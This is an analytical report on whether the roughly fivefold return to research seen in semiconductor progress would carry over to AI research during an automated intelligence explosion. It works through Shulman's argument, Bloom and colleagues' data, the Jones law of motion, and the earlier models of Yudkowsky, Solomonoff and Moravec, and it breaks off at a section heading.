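# Whether the return to research seen in semiconductors would carry over to AI research

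## The claim about chips and AI researchers, and the concepts it rests on

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Whether it could happen depends partly on how much harder research gets as a technology advances. Forecasters often start with computer chips, because there are good records of both the progress in chips and the research behind it.

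In June 2023 Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that the computing operations per second a dollar buys had risen about a million-fold over a few decades. The research effort behind that rise grew only about 18-fold, a figure that Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated for the semiconductor industry from 1971 onwards in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They took this as evidence of decline, because the industry needed 18 times the research to keep up the same pace. Shulman, who had made an early version of the calculation about ten years before, drew nearly the opposite lesson.

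A million-fold increase is about 20 doublings, and an 18-fold increase is a little over 4. Shulman summed this up as "four to five doublings of compute per doubling of labor inputs". If AI systems could do the chip researchers' work and the industry ran them on its own chips, a million times the compute for the same money would run a million times as many AI workers. Keeping the old pace as the research got harder would take only 18 times as many. The industry would then have over 50,000 times as many workers as that pace requires, and the surplus would speed up the research. Shulman added that if the research also needs inputs that compute cannot supply, those eventually become the bottleneck.

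Patel then asked whether AI would scale in a similar way, and whether it makes sense to think of AI as a population of researchers that grows with compute. Shulman answered that if an AI worker can substitute for a human, twice as many computers can run two of them, each working on a different design problem. He added that one can often do better by using some of the extra compute to train a larger AI. He expected software to lead hardware, because a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards, while a better algorithm can run on every chip a company already owns.

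The chip figures describe hardware, so applying them to AI software relies on an analogy, and anyone who does so has to show that the analogy holds.

### Compute, effort and efficiency

Compute is computing power, measured in operations or in the chips available to run them. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Shulman's million-fold increase is in price-performance.

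Research effort means the inputs to research. Bloom and colleagues measured it by dividing semiconductor firms' total spending on research and development by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers that the money could have hired. Spending on laboratory equipment therefore counts as effort, and a less talented researcher on a lower salary counts as less than one researcher. The 18-fold rise is in this measure rather than in a headcount.

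Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it by training compute. If developers once needed 1,000 units of compute to train a model of a certain ability and now need 250, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. One can also define efficiency by the compute needed to run a trained model, and this efficiency may improve at a different speed.

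Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles its chips and makes its algorithms four times as efficient has eight times the effective compute. Most of the recent literature examines a scenario in which the chips stay constant and all of the growth comes from the algorithms.

### The law of motion

To compare chips with AI one needs a rule that connects effort to progress. The usual one comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Others have since applied it to single technologies, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. It reads:

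(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) E^λ

A is the performance of the technology, for instance price-performance or algorithmic efficiency. E is the research effort at that moment. The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of A, so a value of 0.3 means growth of about 30% a year. The constant θ only sets the scale. More effort makes performance grow faster, but the same effort produces less proportional growth when performance is already higher.

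The exponent λ (lambda) governs the first of these effects. Doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A doubles while effort stays the same, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(−β). A β of 1 halves the growth rate, and a β of 0.2 leaves 87% of it. If β is zero, research never gets harder, and a negative β would mean each discovery makes the next one easier.

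These two exponents give the return to research, r = λ/β. The useful thing about r is that one can often read it off two growth rates without knowing either exponent. Suppose that A and E both grow steadily, at constant rates g_A and g_E. Taking logarithms of the law of motion gives

ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln E

The left-hand side does not change over time, because g_A is constant. On the right, ln A rises by g_A each year and ln E by g_E, and these movements have to cancel:

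0 = −β g_A + λ g_E, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

If performance grows by 30% a year while effort grows by 10%, the return, r, is 3. A ratio of growth rates is also a ratio of doublings, so Shulman needed only two totals. Dividing his 20 doublings of price-performance by 4.2 doublings of effort gives an r of about 4.8.

Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it for rough calculations. It can mislead when growth is not steady, especially if λ is small. It also yields only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values. A technology with λ = 1 and β = 0.2 has a return of 5, and so does one with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Under steady growth, the historical record looks the same for both.

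### Why the threshold is 1

Research effort in chips came from people, and it grew because firms hired more of them, for reasons outside the equation. Under full automation, the point at which AI systems can do every task in AI research, the effort would come from the AI systems whose improvement the equation describes.

Let A now stand for the amount of research work that AI does per unit of compute, and let c be the stock of compute that runs the AI researchers. Then E = cA. This is the set-up in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, and putting it into the law of motion gives

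(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

With c constant, the growth rate now depends on A alone, and the sign of λ − β determines how it changes as A rises. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and A keeps growing at a constant rate. If r is below 1, growth slows down, because the research gets harder faster than the AI workforce expands. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls the accelerating case "foom" and the slowing case "fizzle".

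Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. In their examples, progress slows if each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and accelerates if it needs one and a half times as many.

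| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, slowing case | Months taken | Papers needed, accelerating case | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the law of motion, with λ at 1 because the toy researchers never duplicate work, the return is about 0.63 in the slowing case and about 1.7 in the accelerating case. So the finding that ideas are getting harder to find does not settle whether progress will slow or accelerate, because it shows only that β is above zero, and the answer depends on whether β is above λ.

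Nobody expects the accelerating pattern to go on forever, which would fit infinitely many doublings into the first eight months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits. Progress can still be fast at first when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson work out a case with r at 0.7 in which software initially doubles in a month and improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

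The pace of the acceleration depends on the difference λ − β, which the naive method cannot estimate. The two technologies described above both have a return of 5, and both accelerate, but at different rates. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before, so after five doublings the technology is growing about 16 times as fast as at the start. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and after five doublings growth is only 4 times as fast.

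### The return, and the conversion of better AI into research

Patel's 2023 reply contained two separate questions. The first is whether the return to research is as high in AI as it was in chips. It does not have to be that high to imply acceleration. It only has to exceed 1, and the chip figure is far above that. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, with wide margins of error, so the AI figure could well be a third of the chip figure and still exceed 1.

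The argument continues. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think an intelligence explosion is unlikely, partly because each unit of AI progress has become more expensive. Patel now argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went very quickly from useless to superhuman.

It is also uncertain whether better AI increases research effort as directly as the claim requires. The threshold of 1 depends on E = cA, which means that doubling A doubles research effort. This is close to true by definition for progress in the efficiency of running AI. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many. But progress in training efficiency gives a developer a more capable system, not more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues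 consider both cases. For training efficiency, they get E = cA only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to it, an assumption they describe as potentially questionable. Existing estimates of r for AI mostly measure training efficiency.

Tadepalli (2026) extends this objection in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If only the total quantity of research labour matters, then enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and divides progress into efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, and capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In his model each has its own return, and a self-sustaining acceleration needs both returns to exceed 1. Efficiency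 gains alone are limited by the tasks that only humans can do, while capability gains alone spread a fixed stock of compute over more tasks. But the objection can also support the case for acceleration. As Chan and colleagues note, if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, a gain in capability may be worth more than a proportional increase in the number of researchers.

Shulman's claim also has a condition about other inputs. In AI research, one of those inputs is compute, which researchers need to run the experiments that test their ideas. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if research labour cannot readily replace experimental compute, even unlimited AI labour adds only a bounded amount of research effort when the stock of chips is fixed. Acceleration would then require β to be negative,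 which they consider fairly implausible. The semiconductor figure does not cover this case. Bloom and colleagues measured all research spending, including equipment, so their figure gives the return when all inputs grow together. A software-only acceleration would increase labour but not chips, and Chan and colleagues observe that the return to labour alone is lower.

Cunningham and colleagues combine the return and the conversion in one condition for acceleration. In a simplified version, let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1%. In Shulman's claim, s is 1. If s is constant, effort is proportional to A^s and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λs−β), so acceleration requires r × s to exceed 1.

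With a return of 4.8, as in Shulman's figures for chips, s only has to exceed 0.21, which means that a doubling of efficiency has to add about 16% to research effort. With a return of 1.5, in the range of the AI estimates, s has to exceed 0.67, and the same doubling has to add about 59%. If better AI converted very poorly into research, s could therefore still be high enough for a return like that of chips, but not for a return of 1.5.

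This report starts with the source data behind the chip figure, because Shulman counted operations per dollar while Bloom and colleagues counted transistors per chip. It then covers what limited progress in chips and whether the same things limit AI. For AI, it measures how fast algorithms improve, then estimates r to compare with the value for chips. Next, it corrects for the compute that experiments use, duplicated work, waiting time and tasks that AI cannot do. The resulting numbers go into a forecast, which can be tested against the speed-ups measured inside AI companies up to late 2026. The report ends by assessing how much the comparison with semiconductors supports.

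## Calculating the return to research in semiconductors

Shulman's figure of four to five depends on what counts as progress in chips and what counts as research. Bloom and colleagues made most of these choices in their paper, the final version of which appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Their data run from 1971 to 2014.

### What the paper counts

To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. They include Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments, as well as early leaders that are now less well known, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. A list of only recent leaders would miss most of the early research. Intel, for example, accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971.

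Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also do research unrelated to chips, so the paper uses patents to estimate how much of their research budgets goes to semiconductors. Its main estimate includes the entire research budgets of specialised chip firms.

The paper estimates the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If this income rose more slowly than the pay of equally able researchers, perhaps because more people went to college, the method overstates the growth in research effort, and the true return is higher than estimated. Dividing by GDP per person instead gives similar results. In the main estimate, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year.

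The paper bases its figure for progress on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues assume steady growth of 35% a year for the whole period instead of measuring each year's progress separately. This rate is continuously compounded, ln(2)/2, and corresponds to a rise of 41% from one year to the next.

In the paper, research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort. Because the growth rate stays at 35% while effort rises 18-fold, research productivity falls 18-fold. It declines by 6.8% a year and halves about every ten years.

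### Working out the return

Shulman's totals gave a return of about 4.8, which is log₂(1,000,000) / log₂(18). The paper's growth rates give nearly the same figure:

r = 35% / 7% = 5

The results are close because the two measures of progress rose by similar amounts. Moore's law gives 21.5 doublings over the 43 years, and a million-fold rise in price-performance is 19.9 doublings.

The figure of 4.8 is valid only if the totals for effort and price-performance cover the same years, but Shulman said only that the rise in price-performance took a few decades. If the million-fold rise took 50 years and effort grew by 6.8% a year throughout, effort would have risen 30-fold and the return would be 4.1.

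### Why "18 times harder" does not mean low returns

Bloom and colleagues write that the exponential growth behind Moore's law is around 18 times harder to generate than it was in 1971. The 18 is the factor by which research effort has risen. Because growth is assumed to be constant, research productivity has to fall by the same factor whatever the return to research, so the figure isn't evidence that the return to chip research is low.

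A better way to see the return is to ask what would have happened if firms had kept their research at the 1971 level. Take λ as 1 and β as 0.2, the paper's estimate for chips. With E constant, the law of motion gives

A^0.2 = 1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 43 ≈ 4, and therefore A ≈ 1,000

If research effort had stayed at its original level, transistor counts would still have risen about 1,000-fold, compared with 3 million-fold under Moore's law. By 2014 they would have been growing at about 9% a year, a quarter of the original pace. Research effort would have been an eighteenth of its actual level by then, but growth would have fallen by less because chips would have been less advanced, making the next improvement easier to find.

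On one of the paper's two counts of soybean research, research productivity fell by only 4.4% a year, more slowly than in chips. Yet β for soybeans is 3.8, 19 times the value for chips. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the industry did this because computers are useful almost everywhere, and demand for better chips made the expansion worth paying for.

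### Transistors or operations per dollar

The return depends on the unit of performance. Transistors lie in a grid on the chip, so doubling the number along each side quadruples the total. The 21.5 doublings in the total are therefore 10.75 doublings in the number along each side. If performance is measured by the number along each side, the same research gives a return of 2.6.

The unit matters because the threshold of 1 applies only when performance is measured in the unit that feeds back into research, which in Shulman's argument is operations per dollar. Transistors help only so far as they make computing faster or cheaper, so the figure of 4.8 is more relevant than the other, although its data are rougher.

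Transistor counts also leave out some of what the research achieved. In a review of this literature for the OECD, the economist Matt Clancy cites another contributor, Kressel, who objects that much chip research has other goals, such as energy efficiency. If so, the effort aimed at transistor density grew less than the total. If all of the research was aimed at density in 1971 but only half was in 2014, that effort would have risen 9-fold, and the return for density would be 6.8.

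The objection does not make it plausible that research productivity stayed constant. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, published on What's New Under the Sun, Clancy points out that for productivity to have stayed constant, the share of research aimed at density would have to have fallen from 100% to about 5%, which he finds hard to believe.

### Which research to count

Bloom and colleagues repeat the calculation with different counts of research. Their narrow count applies the patent weighting to every firm, including the chip specialists. This makes a large difference for Intel, whose semiconductor patents fell from 75% of its total in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Other versions halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that make memory chips or chips for cars and televisions. Each return below is the 35% growth rate of Moore's law divided by the growth rate of research effort in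 that version.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth in effort per year | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| Narrow, some firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.2 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad, some firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 |

The Intel figure mostly reflects Intel's growth from a small company into a large one. Intel could draw on what the rest of the industry had learned, so its own budget is a poor measure of the effort behind Moore's law. Excluding the Intel figure, the estimates range from 4.6 to 7.2.

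The narrow count suits transistor density best, because it is meant to cover only research on semiconductor devices. Operations per dollar also depend on how engineers arrange the transistors into a processor, and the broad count is more likely to include that work. Combining Shulman's million-fold rise with the narrow count would give a return of 6.6, but this would attribute the progress to only part of the research that produced it.

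All of these counts leave out research outside the listed firms, though Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a discovery in another branch of materials science may improve chips. The omission does not weaken their finding of a steep decline in research productivity, since outside help would make productivity look better. It is a problem for Shulman's calculation, however. If outside research grew faster than the chip firms' own, the calculation attributes too much progress to the firms' research, and the return is too high. An error in the early data would probably make the return too low. If the paper missed some research in 1971, effort rose by less than 18-fold and the return is higher than 5.

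### Equipment, time lags and duplicated work

Clancy's OECD review gives an example of how the count of effective researchers treats equipment. In inflation-adjusted dollars, an industry spends $20 million in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Dividing spending by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half of the money goes on salaries, the industry employs 500 scientists in both years, but its equipment budget grows from $10 million to $40 million.

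Adjusting the spending for general inflation instead of wages would count this extra equipment as extra effort. This would probably change the chip figure only modestly. If graduates' real incomes rose by 1% a year, effort would have grown by 7.8% a year instead of 6.8%, and the return would be 4.4. The return to adding people alone is lower, and depends on labour's share of the spending.

A lag between research and products does not affect the result as long as effort grows steadily. If the lag is five years, the chips of 2014 came from the effort of 2009, which was 29% lower than in 2014. Every other year's chips also came from effort 29% lower than that year's, so the relevant effort still grows by 6.8% a year, and only the constant θ changes. A lag would matter if firms had expanded their research in bursts, because we would then have to match each burst with the right years of progress.

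Duplicated work also leaves the return unchanged, although it changes β. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1. They argue that dividing by wages already gives less weight to less talented researchers, and that duplication is likely to be a smaller problem when a field grows over decades than when it doubles in a year. They also see no consensus on a better value.

As a check, the paper lowers λ from 1 to 0.75, which slows the estimated decline in research productivity from 6.8% a year to 5.1%. Dividing each rate by 35% gives β, which falls from about 0.20 to 0.15. Since λ and β both fall by a quarter, the return, λ/β, stays at about 5. But λ − β drops from 0.8 to 0.6, so an automated chip industry would accelerate more slowly.

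### DeLong's objection

In *Must-Read* (2017), the economist Brad DeLong questioned whether the data show that ideas are getting harder to find. He was responding to an early draft that put the rise in research effort at 25-fold. He counted 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. He thought it odd to be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two.

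In absolute terms, the later step is 32 million times as large. If both steps take two years, each later researcher adds over a million times as many transistors per chip as an earlier one. Research has become harder only if one expects the same effort to produce the same percentage gain. DeLong saw no reason to treat exponential growth as the default just because such models are easy to write down. In a later *Should-Read* note for Equitable Growth, he accepted that progress was getting harder under the paper's specification, but asked why that specification should be the benchmark.

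Bloom and colleagues concede part of this. They call their definition of ideas convenient, and say that a more accurate title might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They use the definition to test a prediction from growth theory. Some growth models assume that a fixed amount of research resources produces a fixed number of innovations, much as DeLong would expect. But the innovations make the economy richer, and a richer economy can give each researcher better equipment. As Clancy explains in What's New Under the Sun, a constant number of researchers can then sustain exponential growth in these models.

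The argument is more convincing for a whole economy than for chips. By the paper's figures, American productivity grew by about 1.5% a year. If research resources improved at roughly that pace, we would not expect a constant number of researchers to increase transistor counts by 35% a year, so DeLong has a good case on the choice of benchmark.

DeLong's objection doesn't change the return, though, because the return compares doublings of performance with doublings of effort and can be calculated without a benchmark. His own numbers give 25 doublings of performance for 4.6 doublings of effort, a return of 5.4.

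In his alternative, each researcher always adds the same absolute amount, so the growth rate is proportional to E/A. Both λ and β are then 1, and the return is 1, far below the return in semiconductors.

### Returns in other industries

With λ at 1, the return to research is 1 divided by β. Few of the other cases that Bloom and colleagues examine have a return close to that of semiconductors. The ranges for crops come from two different counts of agricultural research.

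| Case | Fall in research productivity per year | β | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Firms' stock-market value | 9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Firms' sales | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US economy, productivity | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 4.4–7.3% | 3.8–6.3 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 3.3–6.1% | 3.7–6.8 | 0.15–0.27 |
| Corn yields | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 |

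At a return of 5, doubling research effort eventually multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by 32. In the economy as a whole, where the return is 0.29, the same doubling raises productivity by about 22%. Cotton is the one exception to the pattern of declining research productivity, with a rise of 1.3% a year on one count of cotton research.

Part of the gap between semiconductors and the other cases comes from the units used to measure progress. Doubling the transistors on a chip may be worth much less to its user than doubling the harvest is to a farmer. The figures for firms are also hard to interpret, because a company can increase its sales by entering a new market without inventing anything.

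Even so, the table gives reason not to treat the chip figure as typical. Bloom and colleagues note that an industry with a small β can improve unusually fast. Chips are famous because they improved so fast, so anyone who uses them as the model for another technology is choosing an outlier. If one knew only that AI research was a kind of industrial research, most of these cases would suggest a return below 1.

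The decline in research productivity, at least, is not unique to America. Clancy describes work by Boeing and Hünermund, who find a similar decline among German firms and a much steeper one among Chinese firms. Miyagawa and Ishikawa find that research productivity in Japanese manufacturing rose in some industries and fell in others.

### The years since 2014

The paper's data stop in 2014. The paper acknowledges claims that Moore's law was slowing, but says that there always seem to be such claims and that a slowdown would only strengthen its finding. A slowdown would mean that research productivity had fallen even further, but it would also mean a return lower than 5.

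A slowdown also makes the simple ratio of growth rates misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that growth in chip performance slid from 35% to 27.5% a year over ten years, while effort kept growing at 6.8%. Performance would have grown by about 31% a year on average, and dividing by 6.8% gives a return of 4.6. But because growth was falling, one has to put the fall into the law of motion:

ln(27.5/35) = −β × 3.11 + λ × 0.68

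Here 3.11 is the total rise in ln A over the ten years and 0.68 is the rise in ln E. If λ is 1, β is 0.30 and the return is 3.4. If λ is 0.5, the return is 2.7. The simple ratio is too high in both cases because part of the progress came from faster growth in the early years, which later research could not sustain.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how investment in AI and the automation of work affect the economy, uses an estimate that extends beyond 2014. It sets the return to hardware research at 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. Tom Davidson calculated this in 2023 using data from 2006 to 2022 on graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train AI models.

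Epoch AI also assumes that operations per dollar currently grow by 27.5% a year, doubling every two and a half years. This is slower than Moore's law, but the return is not necessarily lower. At a return of 5.2, steady growth of 27.5% requires effort to grow by only 5.3% a year, compared with 6.8% in the earlier data.

Davidson's estimate is therefore some evidence that the return stayed high. It is weak evidence about the slowdown, since half of the period it covers is before 2014. It also covers only one type of processor, which may have progressed differently from chips in general.

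The default settings in *GATE* give a return that appears much lower, with λ at 0.14 and β at 0.077, a ratio of only 1.8. This is because *GATE* measures research in dollars and assumes that a 1% rise in spending adds only 0.35% to research labour, so doubling the budget adds 27% to the labour. Multiplying 5.2 by 0.35 gives 1.8. The 5.2 figure is the one to compare with Shulman's, because his argument is about adding workers.

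In the model, this return shrinks as hardware approaches a limit, set by default at 100,000 times the 2025 level of operations per dollar, which leaves fewer than 17 doublings. Growth is scaled down in proportion to the doublings left, so when half remain, it is half what the law of motion would otherwise give. Epoch AI calculates the limit from the energy efficiency of current chip technology and treats it as very uncertain, with a range from 100 times lower to 100 times higher.

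## Identifying what limited progress in chips

Shulman assumes that a much larger research workforce would make chips improve much faster. The historical return of about 5 is a correlation, so it supports this only if research caused the progress. But engineers also had better computers every year and borrowed discoveries from other fields. Firms were also building ever more expensive plants, which adding researchers would not supply.

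Chip firms also expanded their research only gradually, by about 7% a year, so nobody has seen what happens when the workforce becomes ten times as large, or ten times as fast, within a year. Size and speed may have different effects. Ten times as many engineers may duplicate each other's work, and none can start on a problem that depends on a discovery nobody has made yet. Engineers who think ten times as fast can make a series of discoveries sooner.

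The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, suspects that much of chip research is sequential. Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research, so it could have hired twice as many researchers, though not easily, to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast. It did not, and Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its best future discoveries to depend on current ones. Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel may also have been waiting to build on discoveries from outside the company.

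### How a chip gets better

Chips improve through better designs and better manufacturing processes. Designers describe a circuit in code, and software converts the code into an arrangement of transistors. The designers then simulate the circuit to find errors and signal paths that are too slow. Designing a new processor usually takes several years. Fixing a mistake found only in the finished chip takes months more, because a silicon wafer spends about three months going through the plant.

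Process engineers work out how to make transistors smaller without ruining too many chips. Production takes more than 1,000 steps. To improve them, engineers run trial wafers, measure the results, adjust the chemistry or the temperature and try again. Some improvements also need new machines. Researchers began work in the 1980s on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints finer patterns using light of a very short wavelength, and chipmakers first used it in mass production around 2019.

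A leading plant takes several years to build and costs well over $10 billion. According to Fortune's *Intel's new CEO drops a bomb* (2025), Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he would invest in factories for the company's next-generation process, 14A, only when he was confident of the returns. Because capital costs were rising, Intel needed a major outside customer as well as its own products. So even after researchers work out how to make a better chip, production may have to wait until someone pays for the plant.

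### Giving the engineers better computers

Chip engineers use the computers that their industry makes, but in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky guessed that this feedback has little effect on the pace of progress. He imagined Intel's engineers working with computers from 1998, or with computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how to build them. The next doubling might take 19 months with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones, instead of 18.

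He based this on a guess that Intel spent little on computing compared with salaries and plants, and he invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, wrote in the comments that more computing power led to faster progress, and that the relationship was probably close to linear. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal paths allow. Engineers find these paths with physical simulations, whose quality usually depends on the available computing power. Harris estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster.

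He was less sure about manufacturing. Process development involves a lot of physical experimentation, much of which would not go any faster, so he conservatively assumed no effect. Since the manufacturing process determines how many transistors fit on a chip, the extra computing would then go into more radical designs, not higher transistor counts.

The disagreement affects the return because the wage-based measure of effort leaves out improvements in the computers that research money buys. Let a be the percentage by which research effort rises when engineers have 1% more computing. If computing per dollar improves by 35% a year, effort grows by about 6.8% + 35% × a.

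Yudkowsky's guess implies a very small a. At one doubling every 18 months, computers from ten years later are about 100 times as powerful. If having them shortens a doubling from 18 months to 17, progress is 6% faster, and a is about 0.012 (taking λ as 1).

| Gain in effort from 1% more computing | Growth in effort per year | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| 0.012% (Yudkowsky's guess) | 7.2% | 4.8 |
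| 0.1% | 10.3% | 3.4 |
| 0.5% | 24.3% | 1.4 |
| 1% (linear) | 41.8% | 0.8 |

The more computers have already contributed to chip research, the lower the return, because the same progress took a larger rise in inputs. If a were above about 0.8, the return would be below 1 and automating the research would not accelerate it. So if better chips were already speeding up chip research under Moore's law, the case for an explosion is weaker.

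Values that high are hard to reconcile with what happened after 2004, when the speed of individual processors stopped rising exponentially but transistor counts stayed on track. If simulation had been the bottleneck, engineers would have needed to spread it over many processors, and a firm that could do this could also have bought more processors and moved ahead of schedule. Another commenter on the 2008 post pointed out that parallel software would have had to improve at just the right pace to keep Moore's law steady. The value of a is therefore probably small for transistor counts, but it could be larger for operations per dollar, which depend more on design.

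### Running the engineers on their own chips

In Yudkowsky's second scenario, the engineers are software running on the chips they design. If they got chips from six doublings later, but not the knowledge of how to make them, they would think 64 times as fast. Research would also go 64 times as fast if their tools kept up.

To see what happens as the chips improve, let s be computer speed and t the time on the calendar. With human engineers, Moore's law is

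s = e^t

in units where speed rises by a factor of e, about 2.7, in one unit of time. Yudkowsky assumes that progress really depends on y, the amount of time the engineers have experienced. For humans y and t are the same, so the historical data cannot distinguish the two. For engineers who run on the chips, time passes at the speed of the chips:

dy/dt = s = e^y

Separating the variables and integrating gives

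e^(−y) dy = dt, so −e^(−y) = t − C, and therefore y = −ln(C − t)

Computer speed is then 1/(C − t), where C is a constant set by the starting conditions. Speed goes to infinity as t approaches C. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth, by contrast, is finite at every date.

One can get nearly the same result without calculus. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then run twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and the total approaches 36 months. This assumes they move to faster chips only after each full doubling. If they upgrade continuously, as in the equation, the total is 18/ln(2), or 26 months.

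Both versions assume that a constant number of engineers produced Moore's law, which sets β to zero, but research effort actually rose 18-fold. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, successive doublings take 18, 10.3 and 5.9 months, and so on, and the total rises from 36 months to 42. It therefore makes little difference to this scenario that ideas in chips got harder to find. The scenario depends more on the assumption that robotics speeds up the engineers' physical work and instruments along with their thinking.

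Yudkowsky was illustrating strong feedback and did not think any of this would happen. By 2013 he expected chips to play little part in an intelligence explosion, because an AI could improve its own algorithms or spread to existing computers much sooner than a factory could deliver new ones.

### Earlier versions of the equation

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had used a similar model. Let c be the size of the computer-science community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

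dc/dt = R x and d(ln x)/dt = k c

Spending adds researchers, and more researchers make computing improve faster. Solomonoff set k to ln(2)/4, so that the human community alone doubles x every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = k(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, c reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff assumed that machines equal to the whole community would cost $100 million and that spending would be $10 million a year, so R is 0.1. At that rate, c reaches infinity after 11 years. It takes 21.5 years with a tenth of the spending and 4.6 years with ten times the spending.

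Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations break down, and instead forecast growth of at least 100-fold. He was least sure that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate, since this had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote computing power V as a function of accumulated knowledge W. If V = e^W and humans add knowledge at a steady rate, the result is Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to V, the result is Yudkowsky's hyperbola. Moravec thought V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. With V = W, computing power grew only exponentially, but with V = W² it still reached infinity in finite time.

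His weaker versions match the law of motion. If V = W^p and knowledge grows in proportion to effort, then λ is 1, β is 1/p, and p is the return to research. V = W is a return of 1, and the chip data correspond roughly to V = W⁵. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec rewrote the model as

dx/dt = x^(1 + 1/n), with the solution x = (n/(n − t))^n

Any positive n gives an infinity at t = n. This is the same threshold as before, because 1/n corresponds to λ − β, which is positive whenever the return exceeds 1.

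Shulman was working on related arguments by 2010. Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) describes a talk he and Shulman gave about claims, including Moravec's and Solomonoff's, that cheap hardware would lead to human-level AI and then an intelligence explosion. They argued that an early explosion would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper also credits Shulman with observing that Intel does not employ 343 million people. The point, which is central to Shulman's later calculation, is that chips had improved enormously without a comparable rise in the workforce.

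### Hanson's objection and the physical limits

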